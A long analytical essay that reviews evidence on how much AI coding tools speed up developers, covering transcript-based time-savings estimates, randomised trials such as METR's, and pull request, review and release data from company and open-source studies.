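In the earlier example, the judge estimated the work at 240 minutes and the developer spent 60, for a factor of 4x. If 27% of the 240 minutes went to tasks that wouldn't have happened otherwise and were worth nothing, the factor falls to 2.9x. At 47%, it falls to 2.1x. Adding the 40 minutes of silent checking reduces these to about 1.8x and 1.3x. These figures understate the speedup, because some of the extra work must have had value or people wouldn't have done it, but they show that these corrections can greatly reduce a 4x factor.

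### Choosing which tasks to give to AI

Even if AI created no new tasks, the factor would still come from a favourable sample, because people give agents the tasks they expect agents to do well. Staff interviewed by Anthropic said they delegated work that was easy to check, self-contained or boring, and usually kept high-level design for themselves. One said they wouldn't use Claude for anything likely to take less than ten minutes. A transcript study therefore can't measure how much AI would help with the remaining tasks. In Deng's example, a researcher with a factor of 4x who spends half the day in meetings would have an overall gain of only 2.5x.

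The comparison also depends on people's own skills. The judge imagines a generic experienced engineer, but METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would finish it faster, so the factor is too high. The bias can also go the other way, because AI allows people to work outside their specialism. One engineer Anthropic interviewed normally worked on servers but had built a complex user interface with Claude. An experienced interface designer might have needed a day for it, while this engineer thought it would have been impossible to finish in time without Claude. The numerator would then be too low for that person.

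Such cases are one reason the bound is soft. The transcripts also excluded other AI tools, so someone who gained more from a chatbot than from Claude Code could have an overall uplift above the measured factor. Deng thinks this is unlikely for the seven people studied. Most of the known errors, including silent checking, generous judgments of success and low-value extra work, inflate the factor, so the true productivity gain is probably well below it.

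### Anthropic's estimates from chats

Deng took the time savings factor from Anthropic's study of 100,000 conversations with its chatbot in 2025, which covered all kinds of work. In response to separate prompts, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would need for the tasks and how many minutes the user had spent, including time for typing, reading and thinking. The average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and the estimated time saving was about 80%, or a factor of 5.

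Estimating the denominator from text is riskier than counting windows that contain messages. The prompt asked Claude to include relevant work outside the chat, but Claude had no record of any. In the study's most extreme example, users spent 11 minutes developing teaching materials that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours, a speedup of about 25x. If a teacher then spent half an hour correcting them in a word processor, the speedup would fall to 6.6x (270/41 minutes). Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't account for such checking and may have overstated the time savings.

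It tested only Claude's estimates of how long tasks take without AI. Rewording the prompt hardly changed these estimates, with log correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions, but this consistency doesn't show that they are accurate. On the 1,000 tasks with tracked times, Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Giving it ten example tasks with their true lengths raised the log correlation between estimated and tracked times slightly, from 0.46 to 0.48, but lowered the rank correlation from 0.44 to 0.39.

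In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR objects to how Anthropic extrapolated from these conversations to whole occupations. Anthropic matched each conversation to a standard list of job tasks and assumed that the time saving applied to every instance of the task. Suppose an office worker translates a paragraph five times faster with Claude. The matching task on the list is translating legal documents and news reports, but the chat is not evidence that this work is also five times faster. People could be asking for many more short translations than before. The same problem would arise if an AI company multiplied the speedup factor for "debugging" by the time its researchers used to spend debugging, because the bugs they now give to an agent may not resemble the old ones.

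According to The Decoder, Anthropic's January 2026 follow-up accounted for how often Claude succeeded at its tasks, which roughly halved the estimated productivity gain.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Unlike METR, Anthropic didn't estimate a time savings factor. It reported that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, but according to a footnote, these are hours in which the agent was running. This figure can't be used as attended time, since the user may have been elsewhere.

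The study measured how much the agent did per prompt. Claude used the transcripts to rate users' expertise in each task, based on how precisely they gave directions and who tended to correct whom. Each prompt led to about five actions by the agent and 600 words of output in sessions rated as novice, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in those rated as expert. The difference persisted when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work of similar estimated value.

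This could be one reason why the factors at METR varied so much. If experts need fewer prompts for the same amount of work, they will have fewer windows with messages and a higher factor. But experts also get more output to read after each prompt, and the window rule doesn't count some of that reading time. Part of their apparent advantage could therefore come from unmeasured time spent checking output.

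Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rather than how many hours it would take, using real job postings as a guide. The average value rose by 27% over the seven months. Anthropic uses these prices to compare sessions and doesn't take the dollar amounts literally. Price improves on time as a measure because a slow task that nobody would pay much for gets a low value. But it doesn't show whether the user needed the work, and a price for finished work is misleading if the session failed.

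### Epoch AI's estimate for Codex

OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, in a public repository, so Epoch AI (2026) could adapt METR's approach without access to anyone's transcripts. Epoch studied the work of 41 core contributors among 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026. Three language models estimated how many hours one experienced engineer would need to produce each change without AI, and Epoch took the median. It then divided those hours equally among the days on which the contributor made commits for that pull request.

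The studies use quite different figures for the two terms:

| Study | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Code | GPT-5's estimate from a shortened transcript | 10-minute windows containing a human message |
| Anthropic, chats | Claude's estimate from the conversation | Claude's estimate from the conversation |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | None; estimated freelance price instead | None; only the agent's running time |
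| Epoch AI, Codex | Median of three models' estimates from the merged change | None; results given per calendar day |

Epoch's figures therefore measure work per day and do not include a time savings factor. In the second quarter of 2026, these contributors produced work estimated to take at least 24 hours without AI on 8.2% of the days they worked, compared with 2.0% a year earlier. The 2.0% comes from only two days out of 101, so the next quarter's 0.7%, from 422 days, is a better baseline.

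The 24-hour threshold can show that time was saved without a record of how many hours each contributor worked. Nobody can work more than 24 hours in a day, so if a day's output is correctly estimated at more than that, AI or some other help must have saved time. For a contributor who worked ten hours, 24 hours of output would mean a factor of 2.4. This assumes that contributors did the work on the day they committed it. Someone who wrote code for three days and committed it all on the third would appear to have done three days' work in one, with or without AI. Epoch had no independent record to check this assumption against.

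The result also depends on the scale of the estimates. The three models ranked pull requests in nearly the same order, but for the typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were twice the median estimates, every day now estimated at more than 12 hours would pass the 24-hour threshold, and the share for the second quarter of 2026 would be 25.1% instead of 8.2%. If the true times were shorter than the median estimates, the share would be lower.

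The increase over time is more reliable than either percentage, because a constant error would affect every quarter. The share of days above 12 hours also rose, from 7.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25.1%. But the code may have changed. An agent can write more tests and longer code than a person would for the same feature, and Epoch AI asked the models how long it would take to reproduce the exact change that was merged, including any extra code. Epoch AI notes that engineers without AI would build less or build differently, so it treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

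## Randomized trials of AI assistance

A randomised trial can estimate how long AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI, which logs don't record. A task can be done for the first time only once, so each task yields a time either with AI or without it. If AI use is assigned at random, the two groups of tasks should be equally hard on average, and the average time of the group without AI serves as the estimate.

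Suppose a developer has six tasks, and suppose we could know both times for each:

| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 |
| B | 200 | 170 |
| C | 90 | 80 |
| D | 120 | 90 |
| E | 150 | 140 |
| F | 100 | 70 |
| Average | 120 | 100 |

The true speed uplift is 120/100, or 1.2x. If the coin flips assign AI to A, D and E, those tasks average 93 minutes and the other three average 130, so the estimated uplift is 1.39x. If they assign AI to B, C and E, the averages swap and the estimate is 0.72x, a slowdown. Randomisation prevents anyone from choosing the easy tasks for AI, but with only six tasks, chance differences between the groups can still be larger than the effect of AI. A trial needs many tasks, and even then it measures an average, not the time saved on any particular task.

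### Tasks, developers or access

Randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI lets researchers compare each developer's work with and without it, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel out. However, every developer has to do about half their work without AI, and developers who know that their tasks will be randomized can choose which ones to submit.

Assigning each developer to work with or without AI for weeks gives them much less reason to hold back particular tasks. It also captures effects that spread from one task to the next, such as knowing a program less well because an agent wrote half of it. But developers differ a lot, so the results are less precise for the same amount of work, and people may refuse to join if they could lose AI altogether. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing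 the unit of randomisation according to how participants affect each other. If teammates share AI-written code, randomising teams makes more sense.

Companies often randomise access to a tool, for example by giving licences to half their developers. Some of those developers never use the tool, and some of the others use a rival one, so comparing the two groups measures the effect of offering the tool rather than of using it. Suppose 60% of developers with a licence use AI, 10% of those without one do too, and the licensed group's output is 5% higher. The offer changed the behaviour of only half the developers (60% minus 10%), so the effect on them was about 5%/0.5, or 10%, assuming a licence makes no difference to people who don't use it. Telemetry can measure both usage rates.

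### METR's first trial

In METR's early 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues randomised whether developers could use AI on each task. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests and forecast how long each would take with and without AI before learning whether AI was allowed. When it was, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. They reported their own times, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review.

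The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but the developers' forecasts suggest that those tasks happened to be slightly harder. To see how to correct for this, suppose the developers had expected the AI group's tasks to take 110 minutes without AI and the other group's to take 100, and the tasks actually took 132 and 100 minutes. The AI group's tasks took 32% longer than the other group's, but only 20% longer than forecast, while the other group's matched their forecast. Becker and colleagues made a similar correction using a regression on the logarithm of task time, which reduced the estimate from 34% to 19%. AI can't have influenced the forecasts, because the developers made them before the coin flip that determined whether AI was allowed.

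METR's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2% to 39% longer, so it only just excludes no effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. If AI made no difference, a result at least that extreme would occur by chance in about 1 of 200 trials. METR's interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, so the slowdown is suggestive rather than established by that standard.

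The gap between what people believed and what METR measured is on much firmer ground:

| | Change in task time | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1.64x |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

Even the favourable end of the interval, a 2% slowdown, is a long way from the 20% reduction that developers thought they had experienced.

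Analysts who ask developers how long a task would have taken without AI can get an overestimate. If a task took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it, a developer who thinks AI cut the time by 20% will put the unaided time at 119/0.8, or about 149 minutes. The developers in the trial were still reasonably good at predicting which tasks would be long, as their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. As with METR's LLM judge, skill at ranking tasks by length doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of AI's effect.

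### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five of them contributed. Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they knew better. The projects were big and complicated, and the AI systems lacked unwritten knowledge of how things were done there. The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44% of what it generated, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

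The evidence on ten other explanations was mixed or missing. Some developers said the experiment had led them to overuse AI, but they were slowed by about as much as those who used it normally. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, which might mean that they did more within each task or that the AI's code was wordier. But those who said their tasks had grown were slowed less.

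The researchers found evidence against the remaining six explanations. For example, the slowdown doesn't seem to come from an unfamiliar editor, because developers who used similar editors in both conditions were still 24% slower with AI. Rule-breaking was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings. But splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves little data in each, and Becker and colleagues present the whole analysis as speculative. They also expected that better models could speed up the same developers on the same projects.

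### Trials inside companies

Earlier trials had mostly found that AI helped. In a trial that Peng and colleagues published in 2023, developers with GitHub Copilot wrote a basic web server in JavaScript 56% faster. Google's internal trial, which Paradis and colleagues published in 2024, found a 21% speedup. Becker and colleagues point out that both trials used artificial tasks. A basic web server is probably similar to a lot of code in the AI's training data, and a developer can write one without knowing an existing project.

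Cui and colleagues ran field experiments on the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. They found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, though the effect varied by company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

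| Trial | Work | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One small set task | Time | 56% faster |
| Google | Set task | Time | 21% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary company work | Number of tasks completed | 26% more |
| METR, early 2025 | Developers' own open-source projects | Time on tasks defined in advance | 19% longer |

The last two results don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. If a developer used to submit ten changes a month and now splits the same work into 13, the count rises by 30% even though the developer has done no more work. METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before random assignment. But its design leaves out any benefit from useful tasks that developers take on only because they have AI, while a count of completed work includes those tasks.

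The developers also differed. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that gains in the company experiments were larger for recent hires. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes little or no measurable speedup among senior developers who knew their code well, and METR recruited almost entirely from this group. I expect researchers at an AI company to resemble METR's developers when they work on their own training code, but not when they pick up an unfamiliar tool for a single experiment.

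Most of this evidence also concerns older tools. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of developer productivity, of which ten were randomised and half were set in laboratories. They tested Copilot most often. Agents that work alone for an hour change a developer's job much more than a tool that completes lines of code. The results are also difficult to pool because studies measure productivity in different ways. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes across the literature, while a typical study used five.

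### METR's second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, some of them from smaller and younger projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Together they supplied more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in task time | 95% interval | Speed uplift |
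|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the newer intervals are consistent with no effect. The returning developers' result suggests a real change since early 2025, though it covers only those willing to return. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a 6% speedup across the whole sample.

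METR (2026) doesn't trust these figures as a measure of how much AI helps, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without it. The problems it lists don't all push the result in the same direction:

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured speedup |
|---|---|
| Keen AI users refuse to take part | Too low |
| Participants hold back tasks they want AI for | Too low |
| METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Too low, because more people refuse or hold back tasks |
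| Developers abandon tasks when they can't use AI | Probably too low |
| Developers work on something else while an agent runs | Could be too low or too high |
| The quality of the finished work differs | Could be too low or too high |
| Developers choose tasks that suit agents | Too high as a guide to value |

Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks. The share of tasks held back could be much smaller, but leaving out even a few can greatly change the measured uplift. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Suppose this developer also has ten ordinary tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.9 hours with it. The uplift is 20/19, or 1.05x, for the ordinary tasks alone and 40/21, or 1.9x, with the large task included.

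The size of the error also depends on the averaging method. A regression on logarithms, like the one in the first trial, gives each task equal weight regardless of length, so on all 11 tasks it would show a 23% reduction in time, or a speedup of about 1.3x. If the developer would never have spent 20 hours on that task without AI, even 1.9x overstates the gain in value.

The reanalysis offers a partial check on this bias. The speedup was 12% on submitted tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others. This is consistent with the selection argument, which depends on AI helping somewhat more where developers expect larger savings. But if the missing tasks were like the 12% group, including them would barely change the result. The bias is large only if AI would have helped far more on the tasks developers did not submit.

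Unfinished tasks probably lower the estimate as well. If three tasks would take 60, 90 and 300 minutes without AI and the developer gives up on the longest, the measured average falls from 150 minutes to 75, which makes AI look less helpful. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Running several agents makes the error harder to predict. A developer who starts an agent, works on something else for an hour and returns might report the whole hour, which makes AI look slow. Another might report only the minutes spent typing prompts and forget the time needed to remember where the task stood.

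METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound, and its progress report (2026) described newer models as causing material acceleration. Both judgments are plausible, since the clearest biases all lower the estimate. But a lower bound of a few percent, with an interval that includes a slowdown, is little help in deciding whether a 4x saving measured by telemetry is roughly right or far too high.

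### Trials on research tasks

Two trials from later in 2026 are closer to AI research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly people could reproduce a published result from a paper's code and data. Five evaluators made 50 attempts on 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences. They made half the attempts with the coding agent Codex running GPT-5.4 and half without AI, with at least one attempt of each kind per paper.

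Attempts without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as attempts with AI (p ≈ 0.002). The true ratio is probably higher, because evaluators had to stop after three hours, and five of the 25 unaided attempts reached that limit while none of the AI-assisted ones did. If those five had each taken six hours, the ratio would be roughly 2.4.

The trial measured how long sessions lasted, not how much of that time the evaluator spent attending to them. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did all the work after the evaluator had started it. Somebody who spent that time on another task would have gained much more than a factor of two. The evaluators co-wrote the paper reporting the trial and knew when they were using AI, and nobody checked whether the reproduced results were correct. The experiments they reproduced had to run in under 45 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about research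 that waits days for compute. It also didn't test choosing what to investigate, since the evaluators were reproducing existing results.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Fable 5. METR randomly assigned each participant to one of the models and gave everyone eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour performance after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 8/4.4, or about 1.8x.

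This design fixes several problems with METR's second trial. Participants can't hold back tasks, because everyone is given the same one, and nobody has to work without AI. Counting active human time also avoids having to decide how much of an agent's run belongs to the task.

However, a speedup measured this way depends on the shape of the progress curve. Suppose the group with the older model has cut the script's runtime by 50% after five hours and by 52% after eight, because the easy improvements have run out. If the other group reaches 52% after five hours, the speedup is 8/5, or 1.6x, even though the groups were only two percentage points apart at five hours. Runtime is also unusually easy to score, whereas a trial of choosing research ideas would need a way to judge the ideas, perhaps months later.

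### Comparing a new model with an old one

The 1.8x is the gain from replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5, not the gain from using AI at all. In principle, analysts can multiply such comparisons:

uplift of new model over no AI = uplift of new over old × uplift of old over no AI

If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5x as fast on this task as they are without AI, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7x as fast. The 1.5x is invented, and measuring the real figure would require a group working without AI. Errors in the two ratios also multiply, and each comparison has to cover similar people and tasks.

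The missing figure doesn't matter to a company that only wants to know whether its researchers have become faster since last year, because it can compare this year's model with last year's. But a forecaster who wants to know how much AI has sped up research since before it was used needs every comparison in the series, starting from work without AI.

METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to make people more willing to comply. Eight hours without AI is easier to ask for than months, but the results may no longer measure what analysts want. One participant in the second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People who are out of practice will be slower without AI than they would have been if AI had never existed, which makes AI look more helpful than it is.

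### Checking telemetry against a trial

METR (2026) tested transcripts as a substitute for trials partly because trials were getting more expensive. A trial that compares two models could help check transcript-based estimates without asking anyone to give up AI. A company could list tasks in advance, randomly assign each to an older or a newer model, and keep its logs running. Without AI, the tasks in both groups would have taken the same time on average, so an LLM judge should give both groups about the same estimate of unaided time.

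Suppose it doesn't:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's estimate of unaided time | 150 minutes | 195 minutes |
| Attended time with AI | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Time savings factor | 2.5x | 3.9x |

The time savings factors imply that the newer model is 1.56 times as good, but the true improvement is 60/50, or 1.2x. The judge inflated the ratio by 30%, perhaps because the newer model writes longer code for the same task, and the company can now correct for this in its other logs. This test can't reveal an error that affects both models equally, so the company would also need people to do a sample of the tasks by hand.

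A trial would need about 1,300 tasks to reliably detect a 10% difference in task time, if it had as much random variation as METR's first trial. At two hours per task, that is about 2,600 hours of work. An outside evaluator would struggle to pay for that, but a large AI company's staff could complete the tasks as part of their normal work.

The company would have to fix which version of each model people use, because an unannounced update during the trial would make the comparison less clear. It would also have to stop people with the older model from borrowing a colleague's access to the newer one. Randomising whole teams reduces this sharing but requires more people. Companies often release tools to their staff in stages anyway, so they could easily randomise the order in which teams receive each new model. Repeating this with every major model would show whether the judge's inflation stays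 at 30% or grows as agents write more of the code.

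## Pull requests, reviews and later repairs

Logs of a developer's own work usually end when the developer finishes a change. Colleagues may not have reviewed the code by then, and faults in it may not appear for weeks. Version control and review systems record what happens after that, so they can show the work that a change creates for other people.

### What the systems record

Besides commits and pull requests, these systems record reviewers' comments and approvals, and when someone merges a change. They also record reverts, which undo a merged change, and releases, which package the program as a numbered version for users. One pull request might have this history:

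| Event | Time | Since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| First commit | Monday 9:00 | |
| Pull request opened | Monday 12:00 | 3 hours |
| First review by a colleague | Tuesday 10:00 | 22 hours |
| Merge | Tuesday 15:00 | 5 hours |
| Another developer fixes a fault in the change | Three weeks later | |

The 30 hours from first commit to merge are elapsed time, not attended time.

Suppose AI saves developers 40 minutes on each of ten pull requests. Colleagues need 10 minutes longer to review each one, and one of the ten later needs a 90-minute repair that a hand-written version would not have needed. The developers' own logs would show a saving of 400 minutes, but the team has saved only 400 − 100 − 90 = 210 minutes. The 90 minutes are hard to find because a later fix is rarely linked to the change that caused the fault.

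### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

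The researchers used difference-in-differences to estimate how much of this came from AI. This method takes the change in a developer's output after they start using AI and removes the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is 1.5/1.2, or 1.25x.

In the researchers' preferred model, pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached 1.46 times the baseline at the level of use seen in April 2026. The growth after the initial jump is harder to interpret because people who produce more code also accumulate more AI use. The average effect of adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the two lowest estimates were not significant at the 5% level.

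The effect also depended on the age of the repository. Adoption raised pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the estimated increase in older ones was 12%, which was not distinguishable from zero. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, also used mature projects.

### What the order does to the inference

Everyone knew from the order which number management was watching. Engineers could raise it by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, submitting more trivial changes or working longer hours.

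He and colleagues found little sign of this. The increase tied to the date of the order was only about 10%. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The evidence from pull request size is weaker than it looks, because AI often writes more code for the same function. Suppose a change takes 60 lines by hand and 120 with AI. If the developer splits the AI version in two, each pull request still has 60 lines, but the number of pull requests has doubled for the same work. The number of files per pull request is probably harder to inflate this way, and it did not fall. Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in merged code may also partly reflect wordier code.

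Developers who never adopted AI faced the same target, so any pressure that affected everyone equally cancels out of the comparison. Its effect would not cancel out if the most eager developers adopted AI and changed their habits in the same month. About a third of the 113 developers in the comparison group had nonetheless written at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored, which probably made the measured effect too small.

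Longer hours may matter more at other companies. In a report on more than 500 developers by Multitudes, a company that tracks engineering work, merged pull requests rose by 27.2% and commits outside normal hours rose by 19.6%, according to Scientific American. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* describes a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers that tried to account for longer hours by adjusting for active coding time and comparing each engineer with themselves over 43 weeks. The engineers opened roughly 40% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of AI use. The adjustment may miss time spent reading an agent's output, as other measures of coding activity do.

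### Who reviewed the extra code

At the company with the doubling order, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer therefore doubled, and the company relied increasingly on AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
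| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed careful reading. The target was merged pull requests, so reviewers also had a reason not to delay their colleagues' work. The data cannot separate this pressure from overload.

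Records of delays suggest that human review time per pull request fell because fewer changes were going through careful review, rather than because AI had made code easier to check. The slowest tenth of the company's merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge at the peak in 2025, and this figure then fell. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the equivalent figure rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114, and was still about 73 in 2026, so careful review remained slower than it had been before the surge.

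AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The labels were not assigned at random, so the AI-labelled pull requests may have been harder in ways that their size doesn't reflect.

Analysts have to separate automated reviews from human ones before calculating any of these figures. Bots wrote about half of the comments at this company. If a bot that responds within seconds counts as the first reviewer, the measured wait for a review is close to zero, even if no colleague opens the pull request until the next day.

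### Reverts and later fixes

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as AI use grew. This is only weak evidence that quality did not decline, because developers often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and they do neither if nobody notices the fault.

Rapid growth in pull requests also lowers the share that are reverts, even when code quality stays the same. Suppose 4% of changes need reverting a month after merging, and a team goes from 100 pull requests in March to 150 in April. The April total includes four reverts of March's work, a share of only 2.7%.

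He and colleagues also looked for later fixes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days after an AI-labelled pull request than after another one. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than spending more of their effort on repairs. The test covered only fixes by the original author within 14 days, so it would miss a colleague's repair three weeks later, like the one in the earlier example.

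The results are therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) looked for such damage in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, and found a temporary rise in development speed and a lasting rise in code complexity and warnings from automated checks. These problems contributed to slower development later. If AI companies' code follows the same pattern, a measurement taken soon after adoption would overstate the long-run gain.

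Surveys by DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, also give reason for concern. Dubach reports in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that in DORA's 2024 survey, more AI use was associated with slightly lower throughput and less stable delivery. In the 2025 survey, more AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with less stable delivery.

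### Comparing organisations

Some studies compare whole organisations instead of individual developers. In 2025, Sarkar studied Cursor's coding agent, released in November 2024. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, he compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with 8 that did not. After the agent became the default way to generate code, weekly merges at the organisations with access rose by 39% relative to the others. LeadDev reports that the short-run revert rate did not rise significantly.

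Comparing organisations captures some effects on colleagues, since a developer who produces more code but slows everyone else's reviews may add little to total merges. But with only eight organisations in the comparison group, an unusual month at one or two could noticeably change the estimate. Organisations that already had Cursor may also have been adopting other new tools or hiring faster.

### From code to releases

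In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work from lines of code through to releases. They combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

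They studied autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work independently. These were the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside developer | Independent agents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9x |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8x |
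| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 1.3x |

The combined figures, a 180% increase in commits and a 30% increase in releases, are sums of the three effects, which the researchers estimated partly in different groups of developers. No single group increased its commits by 180%, and the autocomplete figures date from 2022.

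The percentages also give every developer equal weight, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 100. With agents that work alongside a developer, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Full-time researchers at an AI company are probably more like the most active group.

Developers may also adopt a tool just as they enter a busy period. To check, the researchers studied Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters' commits were still 23% higher after 21 to 30 weeks. Docker itself may have caused some of this increase, so 23% is a rough upper limit on the bias from timing, well below the 109% increase for agents that work alongside a developer.

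Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code and releases to human bottlenecks. Someone has to assemble the code into a coherent change, review it and decide when to publish it, and AI speeds up these steps less than it speeds up writing. In their model, if output at one stage grows by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays fixed, output at the next stage grows by:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

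Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on output from the one before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. The researchers fitted the model to the autocomplete results and got θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Lines of code rose 3.28 times, so the model predicts that the number of files changed will rise by:

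[0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54x

The measured figure was 1.51x. Applying the formula to each later stage in turn gives about 1.09x for releases; the measured figure was 1.10x. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would multiply the number of files by only 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59.

The researchers chose the two values to match these same results, so the close fit is not independent confirmation. Other things could also produce the gap. Wordier AI code inflates the line count but not the number of releases. A project that publishes once a month may put twice as much into each release without publishing more often. The release figures also cover only developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption. Human bottlenecks probably explain part of the gap, but the counts can't show how much.

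More releases do not necessarily mean more value. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spread of coding agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

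The study also suggests that gains grow over time more because models improve than because developers gain practice. Among people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, the effect on commits levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. He et al. could not separate the two causes because developers at their company used AI more heavily as each new model arrived.

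### Code that passes tests but needs repair

Automated test results, another possible measure of finished work, can overstate how much is ready to merge. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects in METR's first trial. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests, none was ready to merge.

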